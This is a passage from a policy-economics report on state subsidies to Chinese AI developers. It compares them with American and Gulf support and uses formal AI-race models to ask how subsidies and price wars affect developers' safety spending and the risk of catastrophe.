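The Chinese state also shapes the market price, which weakens this argument. *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026) reports that state-affiliated investors supplied more than 90 per cent of the committed capital that the data provider Zerone tracked in China's private-equity market in 2025. If nearly everyone in a market invests government money, a price that everyone pays proves little. This objection is fairly weak for DeepSeek, because Tencent and the battery maker CATL were the largest outside investors in both rounds. It would be much stronger for a start-up that only city governments wanted to finance.

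### Moonshot and the hidden layers

Moonshot's state investors are harder to find. The company raised $3.5 billion at a $35 billion valuation, with the national AI fund reportedly among the lead investors, according to KrASIA's *Moonshot AI targets USD 50 billion valuation ahead of Hong Kong IPO*. Nobody has published how much the fund contributed. The whole round bought about 10 per cent of the company, so the fund must have bought less than that.

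The fund does not publish a list of its investments. 战投观察 could trace only about 5.4 billion yuan of spending in the fund's first 21 months, less than a tenth of its capital. The rest is either unspent or undisclosed. The largest known amount is the 1.4 billion yuan that the fund agreed to invest in Kling, a video-generation company. TechNode's *Kuaishou’s Kling AI brings in China AI fund with RMB1.4 billion investment* (2026) also reports this amount.

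The state holds much of its stake in Moonshot through other funds. Cheng (2026), in *State-backed investors eye nation's top AI startups*, names China Mobile, a Beijing AI fund and a fund under Shanghai's Guosheng Group as new investors in May. WireScreen (2026), a company-data firm, traced 18.1 per cent of Moonshot's Beijing company to 18 government bodies, none of which appears on the company's direct share register.

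An analyst can calculate an indirect stake by multiplying the shares at each layer. One investment fund owns 11.76 per cent of Moonshot, and the national pension fund supplied 29.37 per cent of that fund's money, according to 华夏时报's *全明星股东阵营！国家队集中入股，Kimi目标估值飙升至超3300亿* (2026). The pension fund therefore owns 11.76 × 0.2937 = about 3.5 per cent of Moonshot through this fund. WireScreen puts the pension fund's total stake at 7.4 per cent, so the rest must come through other funds.

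Multiplying ownership stakes shows who would receive the profits, but not who has control. An investment fund's manager may vote all of its shares, including those bought with other people's money. A pension fund needs returns to pay pensions, so its investment is poor evidence of political control or generous terms. WireScreen found in August that the founders still controlled DeepSeek, with 81.6 per cent, and Moonshot, with 51.8 per cent.

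### Computing vouchers and cheap electricity

Computing vouchers are much clearer subsidies than shares. A city pays part of a developer's computing bill, asks for nothing in return and reserves the vouchers for AI. But the known amounts are small. Shanghai announced 600 million yuan of computing vouchers in 2025, and Shenzhen offers up to 500 million yuan a year, with a limit of 10 million per company.

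These amounts buy few advanced chips at Chinese prices. 智东西 reports that a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips costs about 19 million yuan in China, more than five times the price in most other countries. Shanghai's entire programme would buy about 32 such servers. A Chinese developer pays at least 15 million yuan more for one server than a foreign rival does, which exceeds the maximum it could get in vouchers from Shenzhen. American export controls and the worldwide memory shortage therefore probably add more to a large Chinese developer's costs than vouchers save it. Vouchers can still matter a great deal to a start-up that rents a few servers.

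Several provinces, including Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia, have cut electricity bills by up to half for data centres that use Chinese chips, the Financial Times reported in November 2025. DeepSeek may qualify, because it is hiring for a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to Sun. In the earlier example, electricity was 5 per cent of the cost of renting a chip, so halving the electricity price would save 2.5 per cent of that cost. The saving could be smaller because Chinese chips tend to use more power for the same work. If they use 40 per cent more, the electricity bill falls by only 30 per cent.

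These discounts are legally more serious than their size suggests. WTO rules prohibit subsidies that depend on using domestic goods instead of imported ones, and automatically treat them as specific. However, the main beneficiary may be the Chinese chipmaker that wins the order.

### Taxes, loans and public contracts

China taxes the profits of approved high-technology companies at 15 per cent instead of 25. The lower rate does not help a developer without taxable profits. Companies can also deduct most research spending from their taxable income twice, which may help such a developer later. If all of MiniMax's $296.9 million in research spending for the first half of 2026 qualified, the extra deduction would eventually save it about $45 million at the 15 per cent rate, provided it made enough profit before its accumulated losses expired. The research deduction is open to most industries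 and is probably not specific. The 15 per cent rate applies only to chosen fields of technology, and American investigators have treated it as specific in cases about goods.

State bank credit could be a larger subsidy, but MiniMax has not borrowed enough for it to matter much yet. If its banks charge 3 per cent and a commercial lender would have charged 8, MiniMax saves 5 per cent of its $133.6 million in loans, or $6.7 million a year, which is about 1 per cent of its research spending. If no commercial lender would have made the loans, the interest saving greatly understates the help, because MiniMax received money it could not otherwise have raised. The subsidy would also matter more if MiniMax received state credit on the scale that Huawei's customers did.

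A public contract is a subsidy in the ordinary sense only if the government overpays. If a city pays 12 million yuan for a system worth 10 million, the subsidy is 2 million. Even a fairly priced contract gives a young developer revenue and a customer it can cite to other buyers, which may be worth more than any overpayment. The WTO definition of a subsidy leaves out government purchases of services, so a contract for access to a hosted model may fall outside it.

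### The dispute about who covers the losses

In a joint report published on 20 November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party conclude that leading Chinese developers withstand heavy losses with the help of state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidized computing. They also see open-weight models as a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent on China. As evidence, they cite a State Council instruction to build an open-source ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy who combined cheap technology exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding".

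The losses and the state shareholders are real, but the committees have a weaker case that the shareholders make the losses possible. Their investigation sought documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. These companies know why they chose Chinese models, but not what interest MiniMax pays or how Moonshot priced its shares. The committees also used public research and classified briefings, so they may have better evidence than outsiders can check. The public figures show that other investors supplied 73 per cent of DeepSeek's October round, so it could have raised most of that money without the state.

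Rhodium Group expects China's spending on AI infrastructure to double in 2026 to 932 billion yuan ($139 billion), or 15 to 20 per cent of the American level. The 28.7 billion yuan that state investors put into DeepSeek in October equals about 3 per cent of the Chinese total. Rhodium finds that a lack of finance and the shortage of chips limit further investment, and the lack of finance is a reason to doubt that state money is unlimited.

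Chinese AI companies rely mainly on selling shares and borrowing from banks, while American ones have turned to the bond market. Rhodium therefore thinks further Chinese expansion depends on the stock market, and expects even more aggressive state investment to go mainly to chips rather than frontier model developers. MERICS also finds that models receive less direct support than chips. The known amounts for vouchers and the national fund are consistent with this.

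State support for chipmakers reaches AI developers only if the chipmakers sell below the market price instead of keeping the subsidy. Developers currently pay very high prices for Nvidia's chips, but they may be getting Chinese ones cheaply, and little is known about what those cost to make. The pricing of Chinese chips seems the most likely place for a large hidden subsidy.

A fall in the stock market would be a good test of the committees' claim. 智东西 reports that the shares of Z.ai and MiniMax have already fallen sharply, partly because early investors became free to sell. If private investors withdrew and state funds kept buying at the old valuations, developers would be getting terms that the market no longer offered. The rise in the state's share of DeepSeek's funding from 2 to 27 per cent might be an early sign of this, but it happened while private investors were still competing to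 invest.

### American and Gulf support

American developers also get help from governments. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. These were purchases, so they include a subsidy only if the department overpaid. Virginia's sales tax exemption for data centres is more clearly a subsidy, because only one industry can claim it. The legislature's audit commission put its cost at $928 million in fiscal year 2023, roughly ten times the value of Shanghai's computing vouchers. However, the exemption covers every kind of large data centre, and AI developers benefit only if they own the buildings or pay lower rent as a result.

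The US government also supports chips more heavily than models. In August 2025 it agreed to take about 10 per cent of Intel for $8.9 billion, most of which it had already promised as grants. It paid $20.47 a share when the market price was nearly $25. The grants were a subsidy, and the government recovered some of their value by taking shares in return.

Gulf governments mostly appear as shareholders. MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi, has bought shares in OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund has also invested in Anthropic. Both funds bought alongside private investors, as China Mobile did at DeepSeek. If China Mobile's purchase counts as a subsidy, these purchases should too.

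Abu Dhabi also provides a clear example of state-funded models. The Technology Innovation Institute, a government research institute, develops the Falcon models and publishes their weights. Falcon is the best-documented case of a subsidy, but it puts less pressure on rivals than DeepSeek's or Moonshot's models do because it competes much less with the leading American models.

### Grading the developers

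The grades below keep the strength of the state link apart from the evidence that a developer receives a subsidy.

| Developer | Main state links | Strength of link | Evidence for the link | Evidence of a large subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 27% of the October round; national fund has votes | Moderate | Strong | Weak |
| Moonshot | Government bodies behind 18.1% of its Beijing company; national fund | Moderate | Fairly strong, but the fund's amount is unknown | Weak |
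| Z.ai | State investors | Moderate | Fairly strong | Weak |
| MiniMax | Bank loans; largest outside shareholder is Alibaba, a private company | Weak | Good on amounts, poor on lenders | Weak |
| Alibaba | Possible cheap power and subsidized chips | Weak | Poor | Weak |
| OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI | Gulf shareholders, defence contracts, tax relief | Weak to moderate | Strong | Weak |
| Technology Innovation Institute | Government institute | Very strong | Strong | Strong |

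"Weak" in the last column means that nobody has shown a large subsidy, though there may still be one. The most useful missing figures are the interest rates on developers' bank loans and the prices developers pay for Chinese chips, compared with what the chips cost to make. It would also help to know which companies received vouchers, what individual data centres pay for electricity and what the national fund paid for its Moonshot shares.

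Z.ai and MiniMax are listed in Hong Kong, where accounting standards require listed companies to disclose government grants, so the notes to their accounts are a good place to start. DeepSeek plans to file for a listing in Shanghai at the end of 2026, according to 刘, and Moonshot is preparing one in Hong Kong. Their prospectuses should give the first detailed description of the grants and tax relief each company receives.

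## How a subsidy to one developer changes the race: the formal models

The known subsidies to Chinese AI developers are small, with the possible exception of cheap chips. A small subsidy could still matter if it brought a follower so close to the leader that the leader began to cut corners. Economists and AI researchers have modeled such races and reached different conclusions, mainly because they make different assumptions about what the money buys, how many developers compete and what the developers know about one another.

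### When the lead shrinks

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, c − s, wins, so any increase in safety lowers a team's score by the same amount. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e = 1, a team dislikes a rival's success as much as a disaster.

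Suppose that the teams know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just under s − Δ, which is then its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). The runner-up is indifferent when the two are equal:

s − Δ = s(1 − e), so s = Δ ÷ e

The leader chooses this level, up to a maximum of 1, because any more safety would tempt the runner-up to overtake. With e = 0.5 and a lead of 0.4, the leader's safety is 0.8 and the chance of disaster is 20 per cent. If a subsidy helps the runner-up halve the lead, safety falls to 0.4 and the chance of disaster rises to 60 per cent.

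In this version of the model, the leader's safety depends only on the gap between the top two teams. A subsidy to the team in fourth place has no effect on it until that team becomes the runner-up. Kai-Fu Lee estimates that Chinese developers are six to nine months behind the top American ones. If the leading American developers are closer to one another than that, a subsidy to DeepSeek or Moonshot would not affect the leader's safety in this model.

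Extra teams do raise the risk before anyone knows who will lead, because the expected gap between the top two of n teams, μ ÷ (n + 1), shrinks as n grows. If μ and e are both 1, the chance of disaster is 67 per cent with two teams, 75 per cent with three and 80 per cent with four. The effect can reverse when each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams then take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

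Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, also expect a narrow lead to be dangerous in a race with no finish line, where companies just try to stay ahead. But Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, suggest that the danger may come from the follower. In their model of rival states, a very hostile follower close behind the leader cuts corners, so the shared risk falls if it catches up.

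Experimental evidence gives some reason to doubt that closing the gap between developers always makes a race more dangerous. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes an idealized race in which a safe step moves a company forward by 1, while an unsafe step moves it forward by 1.5 but increases the chance that it loses everything at the end. The race lasts nine rounds on average, and the company in front wins a prize. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. They also responded to their opponent's last move. However, people playing a game for small stakes may not behave like companies.

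### Cheaper computing for every developer

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study subsidies directly. In their model each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. Performance p and safety s depend on the amounts X_p and X_s that it uses for each:

p = BX_p^β

s = AX_s^α · p^(−θ)

B and A measure how productive the developer is at each kind of work. The exponents β and α measure how quickly results grow with computing. With an exponent of 0.5, quadrupling the computing doubles the result. The important number is θ, the safety tax. If θ = 1, doubling performance halves safety unless the developer does more safety work. If θ is negative, better performance makes safety easier.

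Safety s is the odds against causing a disaster, so s = 9 means odds of 9 to 1, or a 90 per cent chance of no disaster. In the main version of the model any developer can cause a disaster, and the chance σ that nobody does is the product of the individual chances. A developer's chance q of winning is its share of total performance. Its payoff is:

u = σq − (1 − σ)d − r(X_s + X_p)

The prize is worth 1, each developer loses d in a disaster, and r is the price of computing. The equations have no simple solution, so Jensen and colleagues solve them by computer. The program starts with a guess at each developer's choice, then repeatedly updates each choice to the best reply to the others until the choices stop changing. The result is a Nash equilibrium, in which no developer can gain by changing only its own choice. The researchers checked their claims at many combinations of values but did not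 prove them mathematically.

Their Claim 1 is that if developers are identical, cheaper computing for all of them lowers safety exactly when θ > α/β. Substituting the formula for performance into the one for safety makes safety proportional to X_s^α · X_p^(−θβ). If a developer multiplies both kinds of computing by c > 1, its safety changes by a factor of c^(α − θβ), which is less than 1 when θ > α/β.

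Suppose two developers each have α = β = 0.5 and safety odds of 9 to 1. The chance that neither causes a disaster is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 per cent. Now suppose both quadruple all their computing.

| θ | New odds for each developer | Chance that neither causes a disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.7 to 1 | 86% |
| 1 | 9 to 1 | 81% |
| 1.5 | 6.4 to 1 | 75% |

This calculation only scales the inputs and is not an equilibrium. Real developers could also change how they divide their computing between safety and performance. With θ = 1.5, they would have to multiply safety computing by eight while multiplying performance computing by four to keep the odds at 9 to 1. In equilibrium they shift towards safety, but not enough to keep those odds. If a disaster costs each developer half the value of the prize and the price of computing falls by three quarters, the chance of no disaster falls from 81 to about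 79 per cent with θ = 1.5, instead of to 75. With θ = 0.5, it rises to about 85 per cent.

So even the direction of the effect depends on θ. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that researchers know much less about how safety scales with computing than about how performance does. They cite Bai and colleagues, who found in 2022 that helpful and harmless language models scale similarly with size. That result is encouraging, but the models of 2022 posed few of the dangers that worry developers now, and a much more capable system may be harder to control.

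### A subsidy to one developer

A subsidy to a single developer can raise or lower safety, depending on its size. Under Claim 2, a moderate subsidy lowers safety unless θ is low. A large enough subsidy raises it, and the chance of avoiding disaster approaches 100 per cent as the subsidized developer's price approaches zero. At that point rivals can no longer compete, so the winner can concentrate on safety.

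The payoff formula explains this pattern. Let h be a developer's own chance of causing a disaster. At its best choice, it spends these amounts:

on safety: ασh(q + d)

on performance: βσ[q(1 − q) − θh(q + d)]

The term q(1 − q) measures how much a developer's chance of winning rises with extra performance. It is largest in an even race, at 0.25, and falls to 0.16 when one of two developers has an 80 per cent chance of winning and to less than 0.05 when one has a 95 per cent chance. A subsidy that raises a follower's chance from 20 to 40 per cent therefore increases what both developers gain from extra performance by half. It also gives the leader less reason to prevent a disaster, since the leader is now less likely to have a prize to lose. A subsidy large enough to make the race one-sided has the opposite effects.

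The next table shows the solutions to the same equations for two developers that differ only in the price they pay for computing. Here θ = 1.5, and the loss from a disaster is again set at half the value of the prize.

| Subsidized developer's price, compared with its rival's | Its chance of winning | Chance of no disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Four times as high | 37% | 82.9% |
| The same | 50% | 81.0% |
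| A quarter | 62% | 80.7% |
| A tenth | 69% | 81.4% |
| A hundredth | 82% | 84.8% |

Safety falls as the disadvantaged developer catches up, then changes little over a wide range of prices. It recovers fully only when the subsidized developer pays almost nothing. Other values would make safety fall more or less, but the example shows that a subsidy can reduce safety by only a small amount.

The effect of a subsidy also depends on who receives it. Jensen and colleagues model two developers, one of which gets twice as much performance from the same computing, and halve the price of computing for one or both. When θ is moderately high, it is best to subsidize only the more productive developer, because that widens its lead and lets it spend more on safety. When θ is very high, it is best to subsidize neither. When θ is low and either developer can cause a disaster, subsidizing the more productive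 one is worse than subsidizing its rival, because the rival falls further behind and skimps on safety.

Subsidizing the more careful developer is reliably safe only in an extreme case, where only the winner can cause a disaster and the other developer wrongly thinks safety is very easy. When the developers' attitudes differ only a little, the subsidy can do harm, because the rival responds by cutting corners. A government that answered Chinese subsidies with subsidies to its own, supposedly safer developers could therefore make the race more dangerous. If both sides ended up with cheaper computing, Claim 1 would apply, and the result would depend on θ.

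### When a subsidy adds a competitor

A subsidy may also keep a developer from leaving the race. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. In their model, splitting the same total resources among more companies shifts resources from safety to speed, which raises the risk of catastrophe.

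In this model, giving every company more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but the effect on risk depends on the number of companies. Below a critical number, each company expects to benefit from reaching AGI. Above it, companies race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good, because a company that dropped out would still suffer if a rival caused a catastrophe. The effect of extra resources on risk reverses at this number. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the paper's authors work, explains that extra resources can improve safety when there are few competitors, because developers can then pursue both safety and speed. Under this model, the same state money could reduce risk if it goes to one of a few established developers and increase risk if it pays for a new entrant.

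Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, puts numbers on the effect of competition. The model covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Developers choose what share of their computing to spend on making models more capable. Slower development gives safety research more time, so each month of delay can reduce the danger. A developer accepts another month only if it removes enough danger to clear a hurdle:

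hurdle for a racing developer: Nr + κ(N − 1)π

hurdle under a common rule: r

Here N is the number of developers, r is the monthly discount rate, which measures impatience, κ is how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the developers stand to gain. With three developers, r = 0.25 per cent, κ = 7.5 per cent and π = 0.5, the racing hurdle is 0.75 + 7.5 = 8.25 per cent. This is 33 times the hurdle under a common rule, because a racing developer counts only a third of the danger its own speed creates and can also take the prize from the others.

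Gan assumes that three racing developers get through the period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Both figures come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose κ so that the developers would race at that speed. The model's results are for a common rule that sets the same pace for everyone, under which the developers take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe falls to 6 per cent. If the assumed chance is 25 per cent instead, the common rule lowers it to about 4 per cent.

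In the main version of the model, developers also race harder when there are more of them. As their number rises from two to four, the time they take falls from almost 28 months to less than 15, and the chance of catastrophe rises from 53 to 81 per cent. This result assumes that a newcomer does not add to the total danger at a given pace, so when a fourth developer joins, each one's share of the danger shrinks from a third to a quarter and each cares less about it. A new Chinese developer training its own advanced models would more plausibly add to the danger. For that case, Gan's formula gives a hurdle of 8.0 per cent with four developers, slightly lower than with three, so each has no more reason to hurry. Total risk still rises in Gan's calculations because something can go wrong at more developers.

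The model also assumes the developers are equals, which exaggerates the pressure a follower puts on the leaders. Under Gan's odds formula, a developer nine months behind three evenly matched leaders has about a 15 per cent chance of winning the prize. If a subsidy cut the delay to six months, its chance would rise to about 18 per cent, and each leader's chance would fall by about one percentage point.

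One careful developer cannot do much to slow the others either. UChicago Harris reports that in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, competitors respond to a convincing commitment to caution by slowing down too, but Gan finds a weaker response. If one of three developers adopts the pace set by the common rule, the other two cut the share of their computing used for research from 50 to 35 per cent. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent, a reduction about a quarter as large as the rule would bring if it applied to everyone.

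### When developers publish their models

Chinese developers often publish their weights, and in theory publication could slow a race. Gan considers an ideal case in which every developer publishes all its findings about how to make AI more capable as soon as it has them. They all work from the same knowledge, so none can get ahead by moving faster. Each developer's research also advances all of them together, so each developer weighs the whole danger against the benefit of arriving sooner. The racing hurdle falls to r, and developers slow to the pace the common rule would set, even though no rule is in force.

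Real releases fall well short of this, as Gan acknowledges. They come late, and a developer keeps its head start until publication. Developers also keep some research private, which gives them a reason to speed up again. The model also leaves out that published findings reach foreign rivals, a serious omission here because the race is between American and Chinese companies.

Open weights are also limited as a form of publication because they do not reveal the training data or failed experiments. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) distinguishes models of openness during research from its own model of release after development, and DeepSeek's and Moonshot's releases mostly fit the second kind. The sharing is also one-sided, since Anthropic can study DeepSeek's model but DeepSeek cannot download Claude. The leader therefore keeps its advantage while other followers get a better starting point,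 which could add competitors to the race without removing the reward for winning it.

More hopefully, a cheap follower could slow the leaders, even though its models fall far short of full publication. If open models let customers switch easily to a slightly later product, being first is worth less, and κ falls. In Gan's model, halving κ lengthens the race from 18 to 29 months and lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 49 per cent. Whether a follower has this effect depends on whether the leaders value a head start mainly for sales, which a follower can erode, or for something harder to take away, such as using their own AI to speed up research.

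### When developers can respond to one another

In most of the models so far, developers choose once and cannot revise their choice. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two companies change speed at any time. Safety knowledge improves at a steady rate g, measured as a fraction of the companies' top speed. A disaster becomes possible whenever the more advanced company gets ahead of safety knowledge. A company's own progress raises its profit at a rate a, and its rival's progress lowers that profit at a smaller rate b.

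The outcome depends on how dangerous it is to race. If the danger is below (1 − g)(a − b), the companies cannot sustain a safe pace. If it is above (1 − g)a, permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium. Between these limits, either outcome is possible. In one example, a = 2, b = 1 and g = 0.5, so the limits are 0.5 and 1, and the danger is 0.9. Both companies would be better off if both went slowly. Yet a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing gets 0.340 instead of 0.345 for each unit of current profit, and that 1.5 per cent loss is enough to keep it racing.

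In both kinds of equilibrium, the follower races until it catches up. An American developer that sees Moonshot rushing to close the gap therefore learns little about whether Moonshot would agree to a slower pace afterwards. The leader may pause and wait if it expects the follower to slow down after catching up. A subsidy could then shorten the wait by helping the follower catch up sooner, which is the opposite of its effect in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

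*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a companion paper, models trust between companies that each suspect their rival may be a type that never stops. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels, the companies may either stop at once or race until disaster, and when trust is high, two rational companies will probably stop. State money could reduce trust if American developers believe that the Chinese government would keep a Chinese developer going whatever the losses or dangers. Ownership records give that belief only limited support, since the founders of DeepSeek and Moonshot still control their companies. But a belief in unlimited state support could do harm even if it were false, because rivals' behaviour depends on what they believe.

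The models differ on whether the race is safer when developers know more about each other. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, it is safest when nobody knows anyone's capability, even their own. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, secrecy makes a slow pace harder to sustain, because a company can race unseen with an internal model. If its rival finds out after six months and g is 0.5, the company has gained a lead equal to three months of work at full speed. An open-weight release shows everyone what a developer could do when it finished that model, but not what it is training now. In *Racing to Ruin*, somewhat faster detection can tempt each company to wait for the other to stop first when trust is at intermediate levels, and only very fast detection solves the problem.

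### How well the models fit cheap Chinese AI

The models fit best where the state makes computing cheaper, through vouchers, discounted electricity or subsidized chips. They fit less well where it helps a developer sell its model cheaply. Jensen and colleagues' model has no selling price, and the developer with the better performance is more likely to win. Gan leaves revenue from customers out of the payoff. The two kinds of subsidy overlap, because a state fund that covers a developer's losses on cheap tokens also leaves it with more money for training. But money spent on discounts can't be spent on research, so a model of subsidized computing probably overstates how much a price war speeds up development.

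Insofar as the models apply, and if θ is high enough, a subsidized Chinese follower is in the region of Claim 2 where more support lowers safety. The other region requires a subsidy so large that rivals practically cannot compete, which has not happened. Anthropic's revenue is still growing fast, and China spends far less than the United States on AI infrastructure. Chinese buyers also pay several times the foreign price for servers with Nvidia's best chips. A subsidy that cancelled this disadvantage would resemble the move from the first row of the earlier table to the second, which lowered the chance of avoiding disaster by about two percentage points. Shenzhen's computing vouchers would amount to only a tiny part of that move.

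It would therefore be a mistake to defend the subsidies by arguing that a dominant developer can be safe without losing its lead. That argument holds only for extreme subsidies, and Jensen and colleagues warn against extending conclusions about these to moderate ones.

Two simplifications limit all such conclusions. First, the formal models fix the size of the prize, whereas cheap AI models can make leadership less profitable. Second, the formal models mostly leave out entry and exit. Jensen and colleagues do not let developers join or leave, while Gan compares races with different numbers of developers but never lets one go bankrupt. A subsidy might have its largest effect by keeping a company in business that would otherwise have closed, or by driving out a careful rival, and the formal models are little help in predicting when either would happen.

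Developers may not be racing very hard to be first, either. Askell and colleagues point out that later entrants to a market can copy the pioneer's research and learn from its mistakes, which often outweighs the advantage of being first. DeepSeek and Moonshot seem to have done well this way. If the leaders expect the same to happen with every new model, they have less reason to sacrifice safety for a few months' head start.

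*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) better describes ordinary competition for customers. Its model has no race. A provider invests in safety because this lowers the safety-related costs of each sale, so the investment is worth more to a company that sells more. When a rival's costs fall, the provider loses sales and its best level of safety investment falls. A subsidy that lets a Chinese developer serve customers more cheaply would have the same effect. An American developer could then spend less on safety, without speeding up, because it had fewer customers to spread the expense over.

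## What lower prices do to the money and the motive for safety work

A developer that keeps all its customers can still earn less, because it may have to cut prices to keep them. It then has less money to spend on safety (the budget effect). It can also expect less profit from getting ahead, so it has less reason to rush. This prize effect, which most race models leave out, works against the budget effect. Developers that cannot compete on price may also spend more on safety to sell it as part of a better product (the quality effect).

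### How a price cut reaches the budget

Suppose a developer has revenue of $10 billion and a gross margin of 60 per cent. Serving its customers costs $4 billion, which leaves a gross profit of $6 billion for research, staff, safety and other expenses. If it cuts its prices by 30 per cent and sells the same number of tokens, revenue falls to $7 billion, the cost stays at $4 billion, and gross profit halves to $3 billion. To get back to $6 billion, it has to sell twice as many tokens, for revenue of $14 billion at a cost of $8 billion.

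More generally, if m is the gross margin and d is the price cut, volume has to grow by a factor of m ÷ (m − d) to keep gross profit the same.

| Gross margin before a 30% price cut | Gross profit lost at constant volume | Volume needed to restore it |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 37.5% | 1.6 times |
| 60% | 50% | 2 times |
| 40% | 75% | 4 times |
| 30% or less | all of it | no volume is enough |

Price cuts hurt developers with thin margins most. Z.ai and MiniMax have gross margins below 30 per cent, lower than Anthropic's. A further 30 per cent price cut would wipe out their gross profit unless their costs also fell. A price war that starts in China may therefore shrink safety budgets there before those in California.

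Costs usually do fall, which softens the effect. If the developer in the example also cuts its inference cost per token by 30 per cent, its gross profit is $4.2 billion and it needs only 43 per cent more volume.

A developer whose gross profit halves does not have to cut safety work. A $300 million safety budget would go from 5 to 10 per cent of gross profit, and the developer could keep all of it by trimming something else. Computing power may be harder to protect than money. A developer that doubles its volume to restore its profit needs about twice as many chips to serve customers, and if it cannot buy them, it has to take them from research, including safety research. Chips are scarce enough for this to matter. In *There's not enough AI*, the investor Tunguz quotes the heads of Alphabet and Amazon as saying in mid-2026 that they could not meet demand.

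### When investors pay for safety work

Many developers have no profits, although the example so far has assumed that safety work depends on them. Eddershaw (2026), in *The AI Subsidy Will End*, puts OpenAI's loss in the first quarter of 2026 at roughly $7 billion and xAI's loss in 2025 at $6.4 billion on revenue of $3.2 billion. Investors presumably pay for much of the safety work at such companies.

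Suppose the same developer spends $12 billion a year on everything except inference, and 5 per cent of that, or $600 million, goes to safety. Before the price cut, gross profit and investors each cover half of the budget. After the cut, gross profit is $3 billion, and the budget depends on how much of the remaining $9 billion investors will cover.

| Investors' response to the price cut | They contribute | Total budget | Safety at 5% |
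|---|---|---|---|
| They think it is temporary and fill the gap | $9 billion | $12 billion | $600 million |
| They contribute the same as before | $6 billion | $9 billion | $450 million |
| They expect half the future profit and contribute half as much | $3 billion | $6 billion | $300 million |

Investors care about profits over many years, so their expectations can offset or amplify the effect of lower prices on safety budgets. A fierce price war might leave safety work untouched if investors expect it to end soon. But if they come to believe that AI will never be very profitable, safety budgets could shrink even before developers lose any customers.

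A subsidy could affect investors more than an equally low price backed by private money. Investors can expect a start-up's discount to end when its funds run out, but they may not expect the same of a government's. The evidence that state money keeps Chinese prices low is weak, but investors who believe it does could still become more cautious.

### Whether the prize is shrinking

*AI could end up too cheap to control* (2026), a Vox article, argues that frontier AI may become a low-margin business. Investors valued Anthropic and OpenAI at nearly $1 trillion each in mid-2026, although both lack the advantages that made Facebook and Airbnb so profitable. Adding a user costs Facebook almost nothing, and its network of users protects it from competitors without constant upgrades, while an AI developer has to keep building more expensive models. Investors still expected large profits, partly because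 the market is so big and partly because they thought the expense of building models would keep competitors out. Then Z.ai, Moonshot and Alibaba released three models within two months that came close to the American frontier at much lower prices. If cheaper rivals can repeatedly catch up, that expense no longer protects the leaders from competition.

Some writers dispute or qualify this. Big Technology's *AI Model Prices Are Falling At The Worst Moment For The U.S. Frontier Labs* accepts that competition among six or more frontier developers, instead of two or three, could sharply cut margins on models. But it notes that Anthropic and OpenAI also sell lucrative products built on their models, and that Anthropic depends less on selling raw access than it did a year earlier. Thomaaas (2026), in *Unit economics vs. the singularity*, says the outcome depends on technical progress. If progress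 slows, customers can easily switch and rivals can distil the best models, so developers end up competing on price. Tunguz doubts that prices are falling for top models, since Anthropic charged twice as much for Fable 5 as for Opus 5. Anthropic has since cut Fable's price by a fifth, which weakens this point, but Fable still costs far more than most models.

If cheap models do reduce the value of taking the lead, a developer has less reason to cut corners on safety. Suppose skipping six months of testing would raise its chance of taking the lead from 30 to 40 per cent but add $2 billion to the expected cost of accidents. If the lead is worth $50 billion, the higher chance is worth an extra $5 billion, so the developer skips the tests. If cheap competing models reduce the lead's value to $15 billion, the higher chance is worth only $1.5 billion, so the developer runs the tests. The developer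 would be indifferent if the lead were worth $20 billion.

The value of a lead is the difference between what the first-place and second-place developers earn, and cheap models may widen that difference. Suppose the leader would earn $50 billion and the runner-up $20 billion. If price competition costs each of them $15 billion, the difference is still $30 billion and neither has less reason to race. If it costs the leader $5 billion and the runner-up $15 billion, the difference grows to $40 billion.

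The second case is quite plausible. An open-weight model that is almost as good as the frontier is a closer substitute for the second-best American model than for the best one. So while technical progress continues, cheap Chinese models could make American developers more desperate to stay ahead. The prize effect would slow the race only if customers stopped paying much extra for the best model, or if followers caught up so quickly that the lead was worth little.

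### When customers pay for safety

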